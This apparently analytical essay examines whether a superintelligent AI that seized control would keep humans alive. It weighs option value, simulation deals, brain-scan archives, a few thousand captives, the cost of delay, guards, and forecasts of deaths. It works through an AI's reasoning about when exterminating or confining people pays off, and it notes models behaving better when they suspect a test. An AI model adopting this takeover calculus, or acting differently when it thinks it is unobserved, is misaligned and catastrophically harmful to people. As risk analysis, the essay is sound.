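In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligences could inspect each other's minds instead of relying on past behaviour. They describe research MIRI published in 2014 on programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Two superintelligences could also build a third that they both trusted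 and gradually hand power to it, and neither method requires a history of kindness to anyone.

Reputation might still matter between AIs that could hide part of their code from each other. But an AI that had seized the world against its makers' wishes would already have a bad record, and sparing its makers afterwards would only partly repair it. The AI wouldn't know whether other AIs cared until it met them, so it could wait as long for this gain as for payment from aliens.

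### The chance that the AI is in a simulation

An AI might suspect that its world is a simulation and that whoever runs it is watching how it treats people. According to Turchin, Rolf Nelson promised in 2007 that if humans ever built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate hostile ones and turn off any that destroyed humanity. A hostile AI that knew of the promise could not rule out that it was in one of those simulations.

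Matolcsi sets out a more generous version. Humans who had built an AI with good goals and settled much of the universe would simulate a large number of societies on the verge of building AI. If a simulated AI took over but then left people in peace, they would give it ten planets in the real universe. One that harmed people would get a server to run on at best. Because the simulations would outnumber real takeovers, an AI that had just taken over should suspect that it was in one. Let p be the probability that it is. Sparing humans gains it ten planets with probability p and loses it one planet, the Earth, with probability 1 − p. It should spare them when:

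10p > 1 − p

This holds whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi accepts that the AI might lose far more than one planet because its expansion would be delayed, and would raise the reward to match.

The deal requires the AI to alter its own code so that it will never harm people, before it is intelligent enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI fails if it starts testing its surroundings first or merely waits. If the argument works, it supports sparing people more or less for good, through a commitment that an AI interested only in option value would refuse. An AI that held back without committing itself would have a reason to behave only until it felt sure that nobody was watching. Matolcsi expects an AI to grow steadily more sure of this as it spreads through a universe too large for anyone to bother simulating.

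A commenter replied that an AI that had won could also run simulations, in which AIs that ignored human interests came to no harm, to reassure its earlier self. If humans had only a 1% chance of winning, each simulation planned by the AI would carry 99 times the weight of each one planned by humans. The commenter estimated that humans would then have to use about a hundred times the resources that the AI would give up by sparing them. Matolcsi answered that the first AI to take over might not reason in such a sophisticated way.

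Other readers doubted that anyone alive today could commit future humans to the plan, since those humans would be safe and might prefer to keep their planets. This doubt makes the offer less valuable, but not worthless. If the AI thought there was a 50% chance that future humans would hand over the planets, the expected reward would fall to five planets, and the AI should spare people whenever p was above one in six.

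The AI would also have to guess the simulation's purpose. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, cites Robin Hanson's argument that people who might be living in a simulation should, other things being equal, care less about others and try harder to be entertaining. Habdank's solution is to teach AI systems a worldview in which the universe is a simulation that exists to collect training data from human lives and would end if humanity did.

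There is some evidence that suspicion of a test can restrain present-day models. Habdank cites stress tests in which Anthropic's model Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. But an AI that had just conquered the world might decide that the tests were over. Habdank concedes that the most misaligned systems may be the least receptive to the worldview.

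### Doubt about its own goals

An AI may not know exactly what it wants. The 2023 letter suggests that training could give even a superintelligence goals it does not fully understand, or that the AI might have hidden some goals from itself so that nobody could use them to blackmail it. If it later discovered that it cared about people, it would regret having killed them.

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano thinks that nobody can be confident an AI would not care about humans at all, because preferences form in messy ways and there are many ways to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

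An AI that is indifferent to humans would find no concern for them in its goals, but it could not be sure of that until it had examined those goals. It would probably do so early. Matolcsi observes that an AI would be wise to solve the alignment problem for itself before building smarter successors, and it could hardly give them its goals without first working out what they were. The AI might also discover that it actively wants to kill people, a possibility Greenblatt allows for in the Redwood Research notes.

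### When the learning ends

The reader who answered the 2023 letter in the role of an AI played one that wants only to make squiggles, a variant of the paperclip maximiser. This AI accepts the argument from option value. It would probably keep humans in some form until it knew that they were no help, since keeping them would take comparatively few resources. But working out the best strategy would be its top priority, and it would eventually be able to think of everything. The reader wrote, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long," unless there is some more concrete reason that humans help to make squiggles.

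This is hard to answer, because a superintelligence would learn very fast, and keeping humans alive in case they prove useful could stop being worthwhile well before it had learned everything it could. In the earlier example, waiting was worthwhile only while the chance that humans were useful stayed above about one in a thousand. An AI that started at 1% would stop waiting once it had ruled out about nine-tenths of the ways humans might be useful.

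How long the AI benefits from waiting depends on what it is waiting to learn. It can find out whether machines can do human work by building them, and whether it has misread its own goals by studying itself. Greater intelligence speeds up both, but it helps much less with learning about aliens, because news from 100 million light years away takes 100 million years to arrive. The AI could estimate what other species tend to value, but it could not be certain what the ones it eventually met would pay for. The option to trade with aliens could therefore outlast all the others by millions of years. It might not require living people, though, since Soares imagines an AI selling aliens stored copies of human brain-states.

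## Whether extermination could be undone

The argument for deferral assumes that killing everyone is final. Soares's idea of an AI selling stored brain-states suggests otherwise, and even proponents of the argument don't fully accept the assumption. Turchin calls extermination irreversible "by definition", but later in the same text he asks an AI that has decided to kill humanity to freeze people's brains, or at least to scan them and keep the data almost forever. The AI could then rebuild people if circumstances changed, and he expects the necessary matter and computing power to become easier to obtain with time. The 2023 letter asks an AI bent on killing to make sure beforehand that it can bring people back. These requests are sensible, but they also weaken the argument, because an AI that could restore humanity whenever it liked would lose few options by killing everyone.

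### The share that a copy preserves

In the two-period example, humans had a 1% chance of being worth 10 to the AI, and it lost 0.01 by sparing them while it found out. Suppose that it kills everyone at once but stores a copy of humanity, which might be anything from a bank of DNA to a scan of every brain. Let s be the share of living humans' possible value that the AI could still get from the copy, after subtracting what it would take to rebuild people. If storage costs next to nothing, killing everyone and keeping the copy is worth 0.10s. Sparing people is still worth 0.09, so its advantage is:

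0.10 × (1 − s) − 0.01

Only the remaining 1 − s counts in favour of keeping people alive.

| Share s that the copy preserves | Value of killing and storing | Advantage of sparing people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | +0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.099 | −0.009 |

One critic complained that the 2023 letter gave no arithmetic for its doubt that resurrecting people would take fewer resources than sparing them. In the example, the arithmetic favors resurrection, because the AI gives up resources to spare people whatever it learns, but has to resurrect them only in the 1% of cases where it turns out to want them. If the copies were otherwise perfect, sparing people would be the better choice only if resurrecting them took more than a hundred times the resources needed to spare them in the meantime.

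An AI might not know how good its copies of people were. It could copy living people again with better methods, but it could not recover anything it had failed to record about the dead. This gives it a reason to keep the originals, but only until it has rebuilt a few people and confirmed that the copying works.

### What copies would keep and lose

A store of human DNA would let the AI breed new humans, which would be enough for any purpose that depended only on human biology. But the new humans would know only what they learned from the AI or its records. Turchin, who suggests keeping DNA and human history for billions of years, accepts that the information in individual people may take few resources to preserve but be almost impossible to reconstruct after they die.

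Written records lose a great deal too. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. They call such a model a simulation because it matches a person's output without reproducing the processes behind it. An emulation would reproduce the brain's workings, so it would either find the memory or report that there was none.

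Working emulations of everyone would preserve knowledge that people never wrote down, such as the skills of the chip engineers AI Impacts describes. They would also preserve what people remember about one another, so the AI might be able to restart a whole society. But the society would produce nothing new while in storage, and once it was restarted, its members would know that the AI had killed them. An AI that wanted to see how human civilisation would have developed on its own could no longer find out.

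Copies would be least useful for winning the trust of outsiders. The 2023 letter suggests that aliens might be able to tell whether the humans they met were survivors or recent creations, perhaps because the aliens had picked up old radio signals from Earth. Copies might satisfy aliens who only wanted to study humans, but would not satisfy those who objected to the killing. The copies could also tell the aliens about the killing.

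The share s is therefore an average over many possible uses. Suppose that 0.08 of the 0.10 in the example comes from uses that a copy would serve just as well, and 0.02 from aliens who would refuse to deal with an AI that had killed humans. Then s is 0.8, and the AI gains 0.01 by sparing people. If the aliens account for only 0.005, s is 0.95 and the AI does better by killing everyone. Uses that a copy would serve just as well don't affect the choice, however valuable they are.

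This also means that doubts about the usefulness of stored minds need not strengthen the case for keeping people alive. Turchin suggests that an AI might use human uploads as components of itself. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. If that is right, stored and living minds are both less useful to the AI.

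### What brain mapping can do now

Nobody can yet make the kind of scan Turchin has in mind. To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the brain chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a whole brain. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

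The largest complete map of neurons and their connections so far covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that it contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, half a million times as many, and they write that modelling one "remains out of reach".

The cost of mapping a brain is falling quickly. The first map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on zebrafish larvae has cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the emulation report, projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, or roughly $100 billion for a human brain.

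Estimates for the mouse, with its 70 million neurons, have changed even faster. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that checking the traced neurons alone would cost $7–21 billion and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Max Schons, who led the emulation report, now thinks about $100 million and five years would be enough. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, he credits swelling brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and better tracing software. MIT's McGovern Institute cites a longer estimate of 10 to 15 years.

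A wiring map is far from enough to recreate a working mind. Electron microscopes show few of the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another, and nobody can yet work out a brain's activity from its structure. Recordings of living brains would help, but nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal. The closest attempts covered about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae, and about half the neurons of a worm that has only about 300. In mammals, light scatters too much in the deeper parts of the brain for existing methods to reach every cell.

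The models built so far reflect these gaps. In 2024 a group at Berkeley ran a model of the fruit fly's brain that responded to simulated sugar much as a real fly's brain does. Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silenced during the experiment, and that the model could not fly or learn. The startup Eon Systems has since connected a fly-brain model of more than 125,000 neurons to a simulated body and produced several behaviours, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. This work builds on the earlier model, according to Eon's announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

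Researchers at Fudan University have simulated 86 billion neurons, using 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120th of normal speed. But they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the connections that a real one has. An AI with nothing better than this could not bring back any particular person.

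The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) reports that scientists expect full emulations of the fruit fly and the zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades. AI may shorten these timelines. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, expect AI to drive much of the further progress in brain mapping, and a superintelligence would presumably be far better at it than any current system.

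### What reversible killing assumes of a superintelligence

Even a superintelligence would need data, which the emulation report's summary identifies as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Much of that data has to come from living brains. Researchers hope to learn how structure produces activity in flies and fish, then apply their findings to mammals, and an AI could do the same. But if those findings did not hold for humans, an AI that had already killed everyone would have destroyed the evidence it needed to interpret its archive.

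The AI would also have to scan about eight billion brains. At $100 billion each, this would cost about seven million times what the world economy produces in a year. An AI with self-replicating factories might manage this eventually, but not in the first months after a takeover. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers can take as long as they like over chemically fixed tissue, so the AI could preserve the brains first and scan them later. It would then be betting that its preservation method had kept everything that mattered, when nobody has ever brought a person back from a preserved brain.

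Storing the scans would be easy by comparison. Images of one human brain at the necessary resolution would take up 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Existing software can compress such images by up to 128 times, which would reduce them to roughly 16 to 22 exabytes per person. Turchin imagines a few milligrams of advanced computing material holding exabytes of data. If each milligram held one exabyte, the material needed to store scans of everyone alive would weigh less than 200 tonnes.

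The premise that killing is final looks sound for an AI that has only recently become secure, because s would be low for almost everything that depends on particular people or their society. The premise weakens as the AI's technology improves. An AI that could restore anyone at will would have little reason left to keep people alive, apart from how outsiders might react.

### A few thousand captives

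An AI could avoid most of these technical problems by leaving some people alive. The critic who asked for arithmetic wrote a reply to the 2023 letter, partly as advice to a future AI. The critic accepted that the AI might one day find a use for humans, but argued that a few thousand would be enough, just as conserving three-toed sloths does not require a billion of them. The AI could keep its captives in a space habitat and shut off life support or release sedatives if they caused trouble. It could then sterilise the Earth, so that nobody there could build other AIs to threaten it.

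Keeping only a small captive population falls between elimination and deferral and is a serious problem for the argument from option value. The captives would preserve much of what an archive loses. They could pass on languages and skills, raise children from stored DNA, and provide living brains for the AI to study while it learned to read its brain scans. If the AI later wanted billions of people, it could let the captives multiply. Five thousand people whose numbers doubled every 25 years would reach eight billion in a little over five centuries, which is a short delay for an AI that plans over millions of years.

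The captives could not replace everything lost with the rest of humanity. A few thousand people know only a tiny part of what eight billion know, and their habitat would reveal little about how a large society works. Aliens who objected to killing would hardly be satisfied that the AI had stopped just short of extinction. But these losses may be too small to make the AI spare everyone else. Suppose that the captives and an archive together preserve 95% of humanity's possible value, and that keeping the captives takes almost no resources. The other eight billion people then add only 0.005 to the AI's expected value, while sparing them reduces it by 0.01, so the AI would kill them. It would let them live if sparing them reduced its expected value by only 0.001.

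Turchin's reasoning does not rule this plan out. He argues that humans will always be worth slightly more to an AI than their atoms, but he concludes only that any AI will be interested in "keeping some humans alive". He adds that preserving a small group would take far fewer resources than preserving the whole Earth. He still recommends preserving the Earth, because such a rare planet may hold information the AI will need, but the AI could do that with very few people left on it.

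### Sparing the species and sparing people

Greenblatt's estimates in the Redwood Research notes show that preventing extinction would not necessarily prevent the killing of billions. He estimates a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover and that about 50% of people would die on average, so about half of the expected deaths come from cases in which some humans survive. He counts an outcome as extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it, so it would not count if a captive population lasted longer. If every AI that would otherwise have caused extinction kept five thousand captives instead, his extinction risk would fall to zero, but the expected number of deaths would barely change.

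An AI might scan people's brains and run them as digital minds. Greenblatt counts this as death if the person did not consent and would not accept it on reflection, including when they would object because of what happened to them after the upload. He treats forced changes to a person's mind in much the same way if they leave the person with wildly different preferences or in a state the person would consider as bad as death.

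This standard depends on whether the person would regard the result as survival, not on how useful the copy is to the AI. An AI with a perfect archive (s = 1) could regard the killing as fully reversible, but by this standard, someone who did not believe that a later copy would be the same person would still have died.

People who would accept an upload as survival have little reason to find the archive reassuring either. In the example, the AI finds a use for humans in only one case in a hundred, and otherwise it revives no one. Even in that one case, it has no reason to revive more people than it needs or to treat them better than that use requires. One reader of the 2023 letter similarly feared that such arguments might persuade an AI to keep people alive without giving them lives worth living.

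## What deferral costs and how long it could last

The earlier examples used an arbitrary figure, 0.01, for how much sparing humans would lower the AI's expected value. Several writers have tried to estimate the real figure. Christiano, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. He noted that a trillionth of what humanity has today is about $100 a year.

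### The price of a month

Christiano's guess depends mainly on how long sparing humans would delay the AI. An AI that built up its industry as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat and kill many people. Keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down, probably by more like a month than a year. Views like MIRI's would imply hours or days, but he finds those views implausible. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt puts the delay at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He thinks this would probably take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually reach.

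The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains how a delay turns into lost resources. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. Anything that left the Earth today, even at the speed of light, could reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. That distance shrinks by about one light year every year. Because volume varies with the cube of the radius, the share of the volume lost each year is about three times the share of the radius:

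3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds the loss from a year's delay to one part in five billion, or roughly three of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. A month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion, and a million years loses only about 0.02%. The shares lost are much the same for slower spacecraft, down to 2% of the speed of light. They would change if the standard model of the universe's expansion is wrong.

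At Ord's rate, Christiano's billionth works out to a delay of five years, and his trillionth to less than two days. His guess of about a month is well within that range.

### Matter and energy

Turchin instead estimates the mass needed to keep humans alive. The International Space Station weighs 300 tonnes and supports six people, or 50 tonnes each. He assumes an AI could manage with 10 tonnes per person, so a habitat for everyone would weigh around 100 billion tonnes. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much, and he reckons it makes up half of the solid matter easily available in the inner Solar System. The habitat would therefore use about one part in 100 billion of that matter. He adds that building it would also take very little time, energy and computation, but he doesn't calculate these, and Christiano and Greenblatt expect time to matter most.

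In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has surrounded the Sun with a Dyson shell, a structure that collects all its light. If the AI left a hole for the Earth's sunlight, it would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Human bodies need far less than that. At about 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 billion watts.

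| What the AI gives up | Share | Of what | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's delay | 1 in 5 billion | The reachable universe | Ord |
| A month's delay | 1 in 60 billion | The reachable universe | Ord |
| Sunlight for the whole Earth | 1 in 2.2 billion | The Sun's output | Yudkowsky |
| Energy for human bodies alone | 1 in 500 trillion | The Sun's output | Yudkowsky |
| A space habitat for everyone | 1 in 100 billion | Solid matter in the inner Solar System | Turchin |
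| Running everyone as uploads | 1 in a trillion, perhaps less | All long-run resources | Redwood Research |

The shares in the table are fractions of very different totals, even though they look similar. The sunlight and the habitat come out of one planetary system, while a delay reduces the total that the AI will ever reach. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars, so an AI that expects to use most of them would lose almost nothing by giving up a two-billionth of one star. Matter and energy near the Earth would be useful to such an AI mainly because having more of them early could help it leave sooner.

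The AI could also choose how to keep people alive. Greenblatt expects that preserving the Earth would take the most resources, keeping people's bodies alive somewhere else would take less, and uploading them would take the least. An AI with only a slight reason to keep humans might therefore boil the oceans and put people in a shelter.

### A small share of a very large total

Most of Yudkowsky's essay argues that an AI wouldn't spare the Earth just because it would lose little by doing so. The Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of the $170 billion that the businessman Bernard Arnault owned, and Arnault would not give a stranger $77 just because he could afford to. This is a good answer to people who expect an AI to leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is large. It doesn't refute the argument for deferral, in which the AI gets something in return.

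The AI still has to gain more from waiting than it loses. By Ord's figures, a month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or at least ten billion stars that a paperclip maximiser could have turned into paperclips. If it saw a 1% chance that humans would prove useful, it should accept that delay only if useful humans would be worth more than 25 galaxies to it. It is hard to see how human labour or information could be worth so much. An alien civilisation with millions of galaxies might give that much in a trade, so the trade most likely to justify the delay is also the one that would take the longest to arrange.

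Commenters on the Redwood Research notes argued at length about whether an AI would weigh the cost of sparing humans as a share of its resources or as an absolute amount. One compared the choice to buying fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Another calculated that one person, together with a hundred times that person's weight in supporting matter, could be turned into a computer that did as much in a second as all of today's computers would do in three billion years. The matter involved comes to about eight tonnes per person, close to Turchin's figure, but the commenter concluded that an AI would never leave that much to living people.

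Greenblatt replied that he had in mind an AI willing to spend a tiny share of its resources on humans however rich it became, as people sometimes do for causes they care about slightly. He accepted that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans alive. An indifferent AI would not set aside any such share. It would compare the quarter of a galaxy with whatever it might gain from humans, and owning billions of other galaxies would make no difference.

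This makes it easier for an AI to keep a few thousand captives than to spare everyone. A small habitat in space would not require a livable Earth, so the AI could keep the captives with almost no delay. Leaving the other eight billion people on Earth would delay it by a month.

### Impatience and races

The delay would matter much more to an impatient AI. Greenblatt's example is an AI for which losing a month is far worse than losing one part in a million of its resources. A month's delay would be as bad as losing one part in a million if the AI valued resources just 0.0012% less for each year it had to wait for them. If it discounted the future by 1% a year, a month's delay would lose about 0.08% of everything it valued, which is 50 million times the loss from the expansion of the universe.

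Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would have less reason to take over, especially if a takeover would take so long that it lost most of its value to them. They would also be more willing to accept deals from humans. Both tendencies make it less likely that the AI in control would be impatient, but they would not help people if that AI were impatient anyway.

Competition could have the same effect. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If all the AIs expanded a few days later, together they would lose almost nothing, but one that got a few days ahead of the others could end up with a much larger share. Suppose two AIs are equally large and each one's industry doubles every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its rival becomes twice its size. If they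 then divide the universe in proportion to their industry, the one that paused gets a third instead of half. It loses a sixth of the universe, ten billion times what an AI with no competitors would lose by pausing for a month.

Soares replied that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could easily gain a decisive lead. Another commenter thought that several AIs could agree to divide the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. If they could make such an agreement, they could also agree to slow down together, so that they would again give up little by protecting people, but at least one of them would have to care enough about keeping people alive to ask for this.

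In his own notes, Greenblatt adds that an AI with a slight reason to keep people alive might never get around to it. Human organisations almost never manage to pursue an extremely small priority unrelated to the rest of their work, even when it would take very little money. He thinks such neglect by an AI is plausible but unlikely.

### The expense of guards

An AI that spares people also has to stop them from creating a rival superintelligence. Soares argues that taking people apart would be much easier than building monitoring that could find and stop every attempt while the people being watched did their best to subvert it.

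Carl Shulman, who has written widely on advanced AI, answered in the comments that an AI would have enough resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every human. He thought the guards would use little compared with what human bodies consume, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's total resources. They could also run the human habitat and control its technology. They would be more copies of the AI systems and robots the AI already used everywhere else.

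Shulman gives no figures for the guards' power use. If each person had ten guards, each running on 1,000 watts (more than his comparison with human bodies implies), guarding eight billion people would take 80 trillion watts. Ord puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts, so an AI that had only just taken over the world's power stations could power less than a sixth of these guards. It would have to rely on simpler measures, such as taking away people's computers. An AI that had enclosed the Sun would need only one part in five trillion of the Sun's output to run all the guards.

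Soares imagines humans who still have enough freedom and equipment to attempt a secret project, and one project that escaped notice could be disastrous. In Shulman's scenario, superintelligent systems already run the machinery, so humans could hardly build anything without the guards' help. He also assumes that the guards are "impregnable", meaning that nobody could hack them or turn them against the AI. This is a strong assumption about tens of billions of separate systems, although an AI whose copies were easy to corrupt would have the same problem everywhere it used them.

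Killing people may well be easier than guarding them, as Soares thinks, even if guarding them would use negligible power, as Shulman thinks. An AI with nothing to gain from living humans would choose the easier course, but one that valued the option of using them later could spare the power to guard them, if the guarding worked.

Ord's figures indicate how well safeguards against humans would have to work. He points out that a civilisation should accept a year's delay to improve its chance of success by even one part in five billion. By the same reasoning, a one in 60 billion chance of losing everything is as bad for an AI as a month's delay. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one in a billion chance that humans would seriously inconvenience it. He did not say that the inconvenience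 would mean losing everything. If it did, a chance of exactly one in a billion would be as bad as a five-year delay, or 60 times as bad as the month spent keeping the Earth livable. The remaining risk could easily outweigh both upkeep and safeguards, even at a level of safety that would sound excellent to a human engineer. It is a separate question whether monitoring could keep the risk that low as people learned more.

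### Whether the motive to kill fades

Turchin claims that both reasons for killing people fade as the AI grows. To support this, he expresses the value of sparing humanity as a sum. He adds the chance of satisfying whoever might be running a simulation, deals with distant agents, and any other uses for humans, then subtracts the value of removing the risk from humans and the value of their atoms and habitat. Humanity survives if the total stays above zero at every stage of the AI's existence.

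The value of the atoms would certainly shrink as the AI's energy supply grew. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as that area receives from the Sun in a day. If that held everywhere on Earth, an AI that still depended on the planet's sunlight would gain ten days' supply by burning the whole biosphere. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as the Earth receives, so an AI that had enclosed the Sun would collect the same energy in less than half a millisecond.

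But the total could still turn negative even if the amounts being subtracted shrink, because the AI's uses for humans also shrink as its machines improve and it finishes learning what people can teach it. Turchin asserts that the value of living humans will always shrink more slowly than those amounts, and at one point says it is safe to estimate their usefulness at 1% of the value of everything the AI has. He does not derive this figure, and an AI with billions of galaxies would have no obvious reason to value humans as much as hundreds of millions of galaxies.

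Timing is also a problem, because an AI has to start its expansion from the Earth, where the factories and power stations are, long before the Earth stops mattering. Greenblatt argues in the Redwood Research notes that this expansion would kill everyone by default. The AI might boil the oceans, take apart the biosphere or the whole planet for materials, or kill people who were only slightly in its way. People would survive only if the AI had some motive for protecting them, and no longer fearing them would not give it that motive.

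According to Ord's figures, the Earth intercepts about 200,000 trillion watts of sunlight, around 17,000 times the power humanity uses now. Industry that started at humanity's present level would use that much after 14 doublings. If nearly all of it were on the Earth's surface, it would give off as much heat as the planet receives from the Sun, and people could not survive outdoors. Industry would reach that point in 14 years if it doubled every year, or in just over one year if it doubled every month. An AI that wanted to keep people on Earth would have to move most of its industry into space before then.

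Turchin accepts that an AI in a hurry to enclose the Sun would probably destroy the Earth, since the planet holds so much of the available rock and metal. He hopes it would prefer the asteroids, because lifting material out of the Earth's gravity is hard. Soares's earlier point applies here too, because an AI that mined the asteroids first could still mine the Earth afterwards.

People who survived the expansion would be better off in one respect, because the AI would already have lost the month and could not get it back by killing them. It would gain only their matter and their small share of sunlight. Turchin suggests that hunting people down might take more effort than their atoms were worth, in which case the AI might leave them alone as "a form of garbage". They could survive this way for a long time, but only until the AI wanted the planet for something else. If it no longer expected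 anything from humans, it would have no reason to slow down a second time.

### Forecasts of deaths after a takeover

Greenblatt's estimate that around half of all people would die if misaligned AIs took over, with a 25% chance of extinction, combines three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% of people die on average |
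| An active wish to kill people or alter them as badly | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| Killing to take or keep power | 5%, if expansion has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people die on average, under the same condition |

He bases the figures for industrial expansion on his views about motives. He gives an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that this motive would not be enough, because of impatience, competition or neglect. The chance that such a motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70%. He then raises people's chances a little, since the AI might have a much stronger motive or might not want to expand quickly.

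These are judgements, and Greenblatt's have changed. In an earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that an AI which took over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone. When another reader asked why the number was so high, he said it felt more like a third that day. He later edited the comment to say about 20%.

Readers of the Redwood Research notes disagreed most about killing to take power. One thought that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots, because this would simplify the rest of its plan and stop humans from interfering. Greenblatt answered that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and that an AI might do better by building up its power slowly. He compared this with human coups, which often involve surprisingly little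 bloodshed. Others replied that coup leaders want people to rule over, and an AI might not. A secure AI already has power, so this disagreement affects how many people would still be alive by then, but not what the AI should do with them.

In a 2026 post responding to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. He argues that people would notice if the oceans were about to boil and would fight desperately, so either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He sees few ways for it to kill billions and leave the rest alive. He compares this to fatal airliner crashes. Roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill around half the passengers.

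The point about resistance matters for deferral because it connects two motives that Greenblatt treats separately. An AI that let its industry destroy the human habitat would give people a reason to attack it, which would give it a security reason to kill them. Protecting the habitat would make people less likely to resist, and this would partly offset the burden of protecting it. The comparison with airliners is weaker, because an AI could choose to keep a few thousand captives, whereas nobody chooses how many passengers a crash will kill. Levin allows for this, but he puts a tiny captive population in the same category as extinction.

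His 89% also depends on an assumption about takeovers that spare people. Across all possible futures, including those without a takeover, he gives a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny captive remnant, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures produce 89% if every takeover falls into the first two groups and those in the second kill about half of humanity:

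(29 + 0.5 × 8) / (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89

On this reading, no AI takes over and then leaves nearly everyone alive, so the estimate rules out large-scale deferral from the start. Levin also doubts that an AI would calculate carefully about galaxies. He writes that when present-day models defy humans, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or malicious persona, and that a more powerful AI in such a state might kill everyone even if this harmed its own goals.

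Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction is as low as 25% because he expects most AIs to care at least slightly about humans or to have at least a small outside incentive to keep them alive. He thinks all humans would die if the AIs in control had neither motive, so his lower figures should not reassure anyone about an indifferent AI.

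## When human capability grows faster than monitoring

An AI that had just taken over might keep the danger from humans very low for a year or two. The counterargument mostly concerns later years, when human capability may have outgrown the AI's monitoring. If the AI put off killing humans because that can't be undone, it would risk losing control permanently.

### Two irreversible losses

Governments face a similar conflict over pollution. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility that favor opposite choices. A power company that installs filters can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. But pollution that builds up in the meantime may never go away, which is a reason to act immediately. An AI that killed everyone couldn't undo it, just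 as the company can't recover what it spent on filters. But human capability would keep growing while the AI waited, as the pollution does.

Pindyck (2001) works through an example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. A policy would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a one-time cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but after ten years that figure will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Acting now is $0.5 billion better than never acting. The government could also wait ten years and act only if the damage is high. Waiting saves it $1.33 billion on average, because it spends the money later or not at all, while the extra pollution does an expected $1.24 billion of damage. Waiting is therefore $87 million better than acting now.

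This assumes that 2% of the pollution disappears each year. If only 1% does, the expected damage from waiting rises to $1.49 billion, and the government should act now. The saving from waiting is the same, so the answer changes only because the damage lasts longer. If pollution disappears as soon as emissions stop, there is no case for acting early. An AI would similarly risk less by waiting if it could reduce human capability whenever that capability had grown too far.

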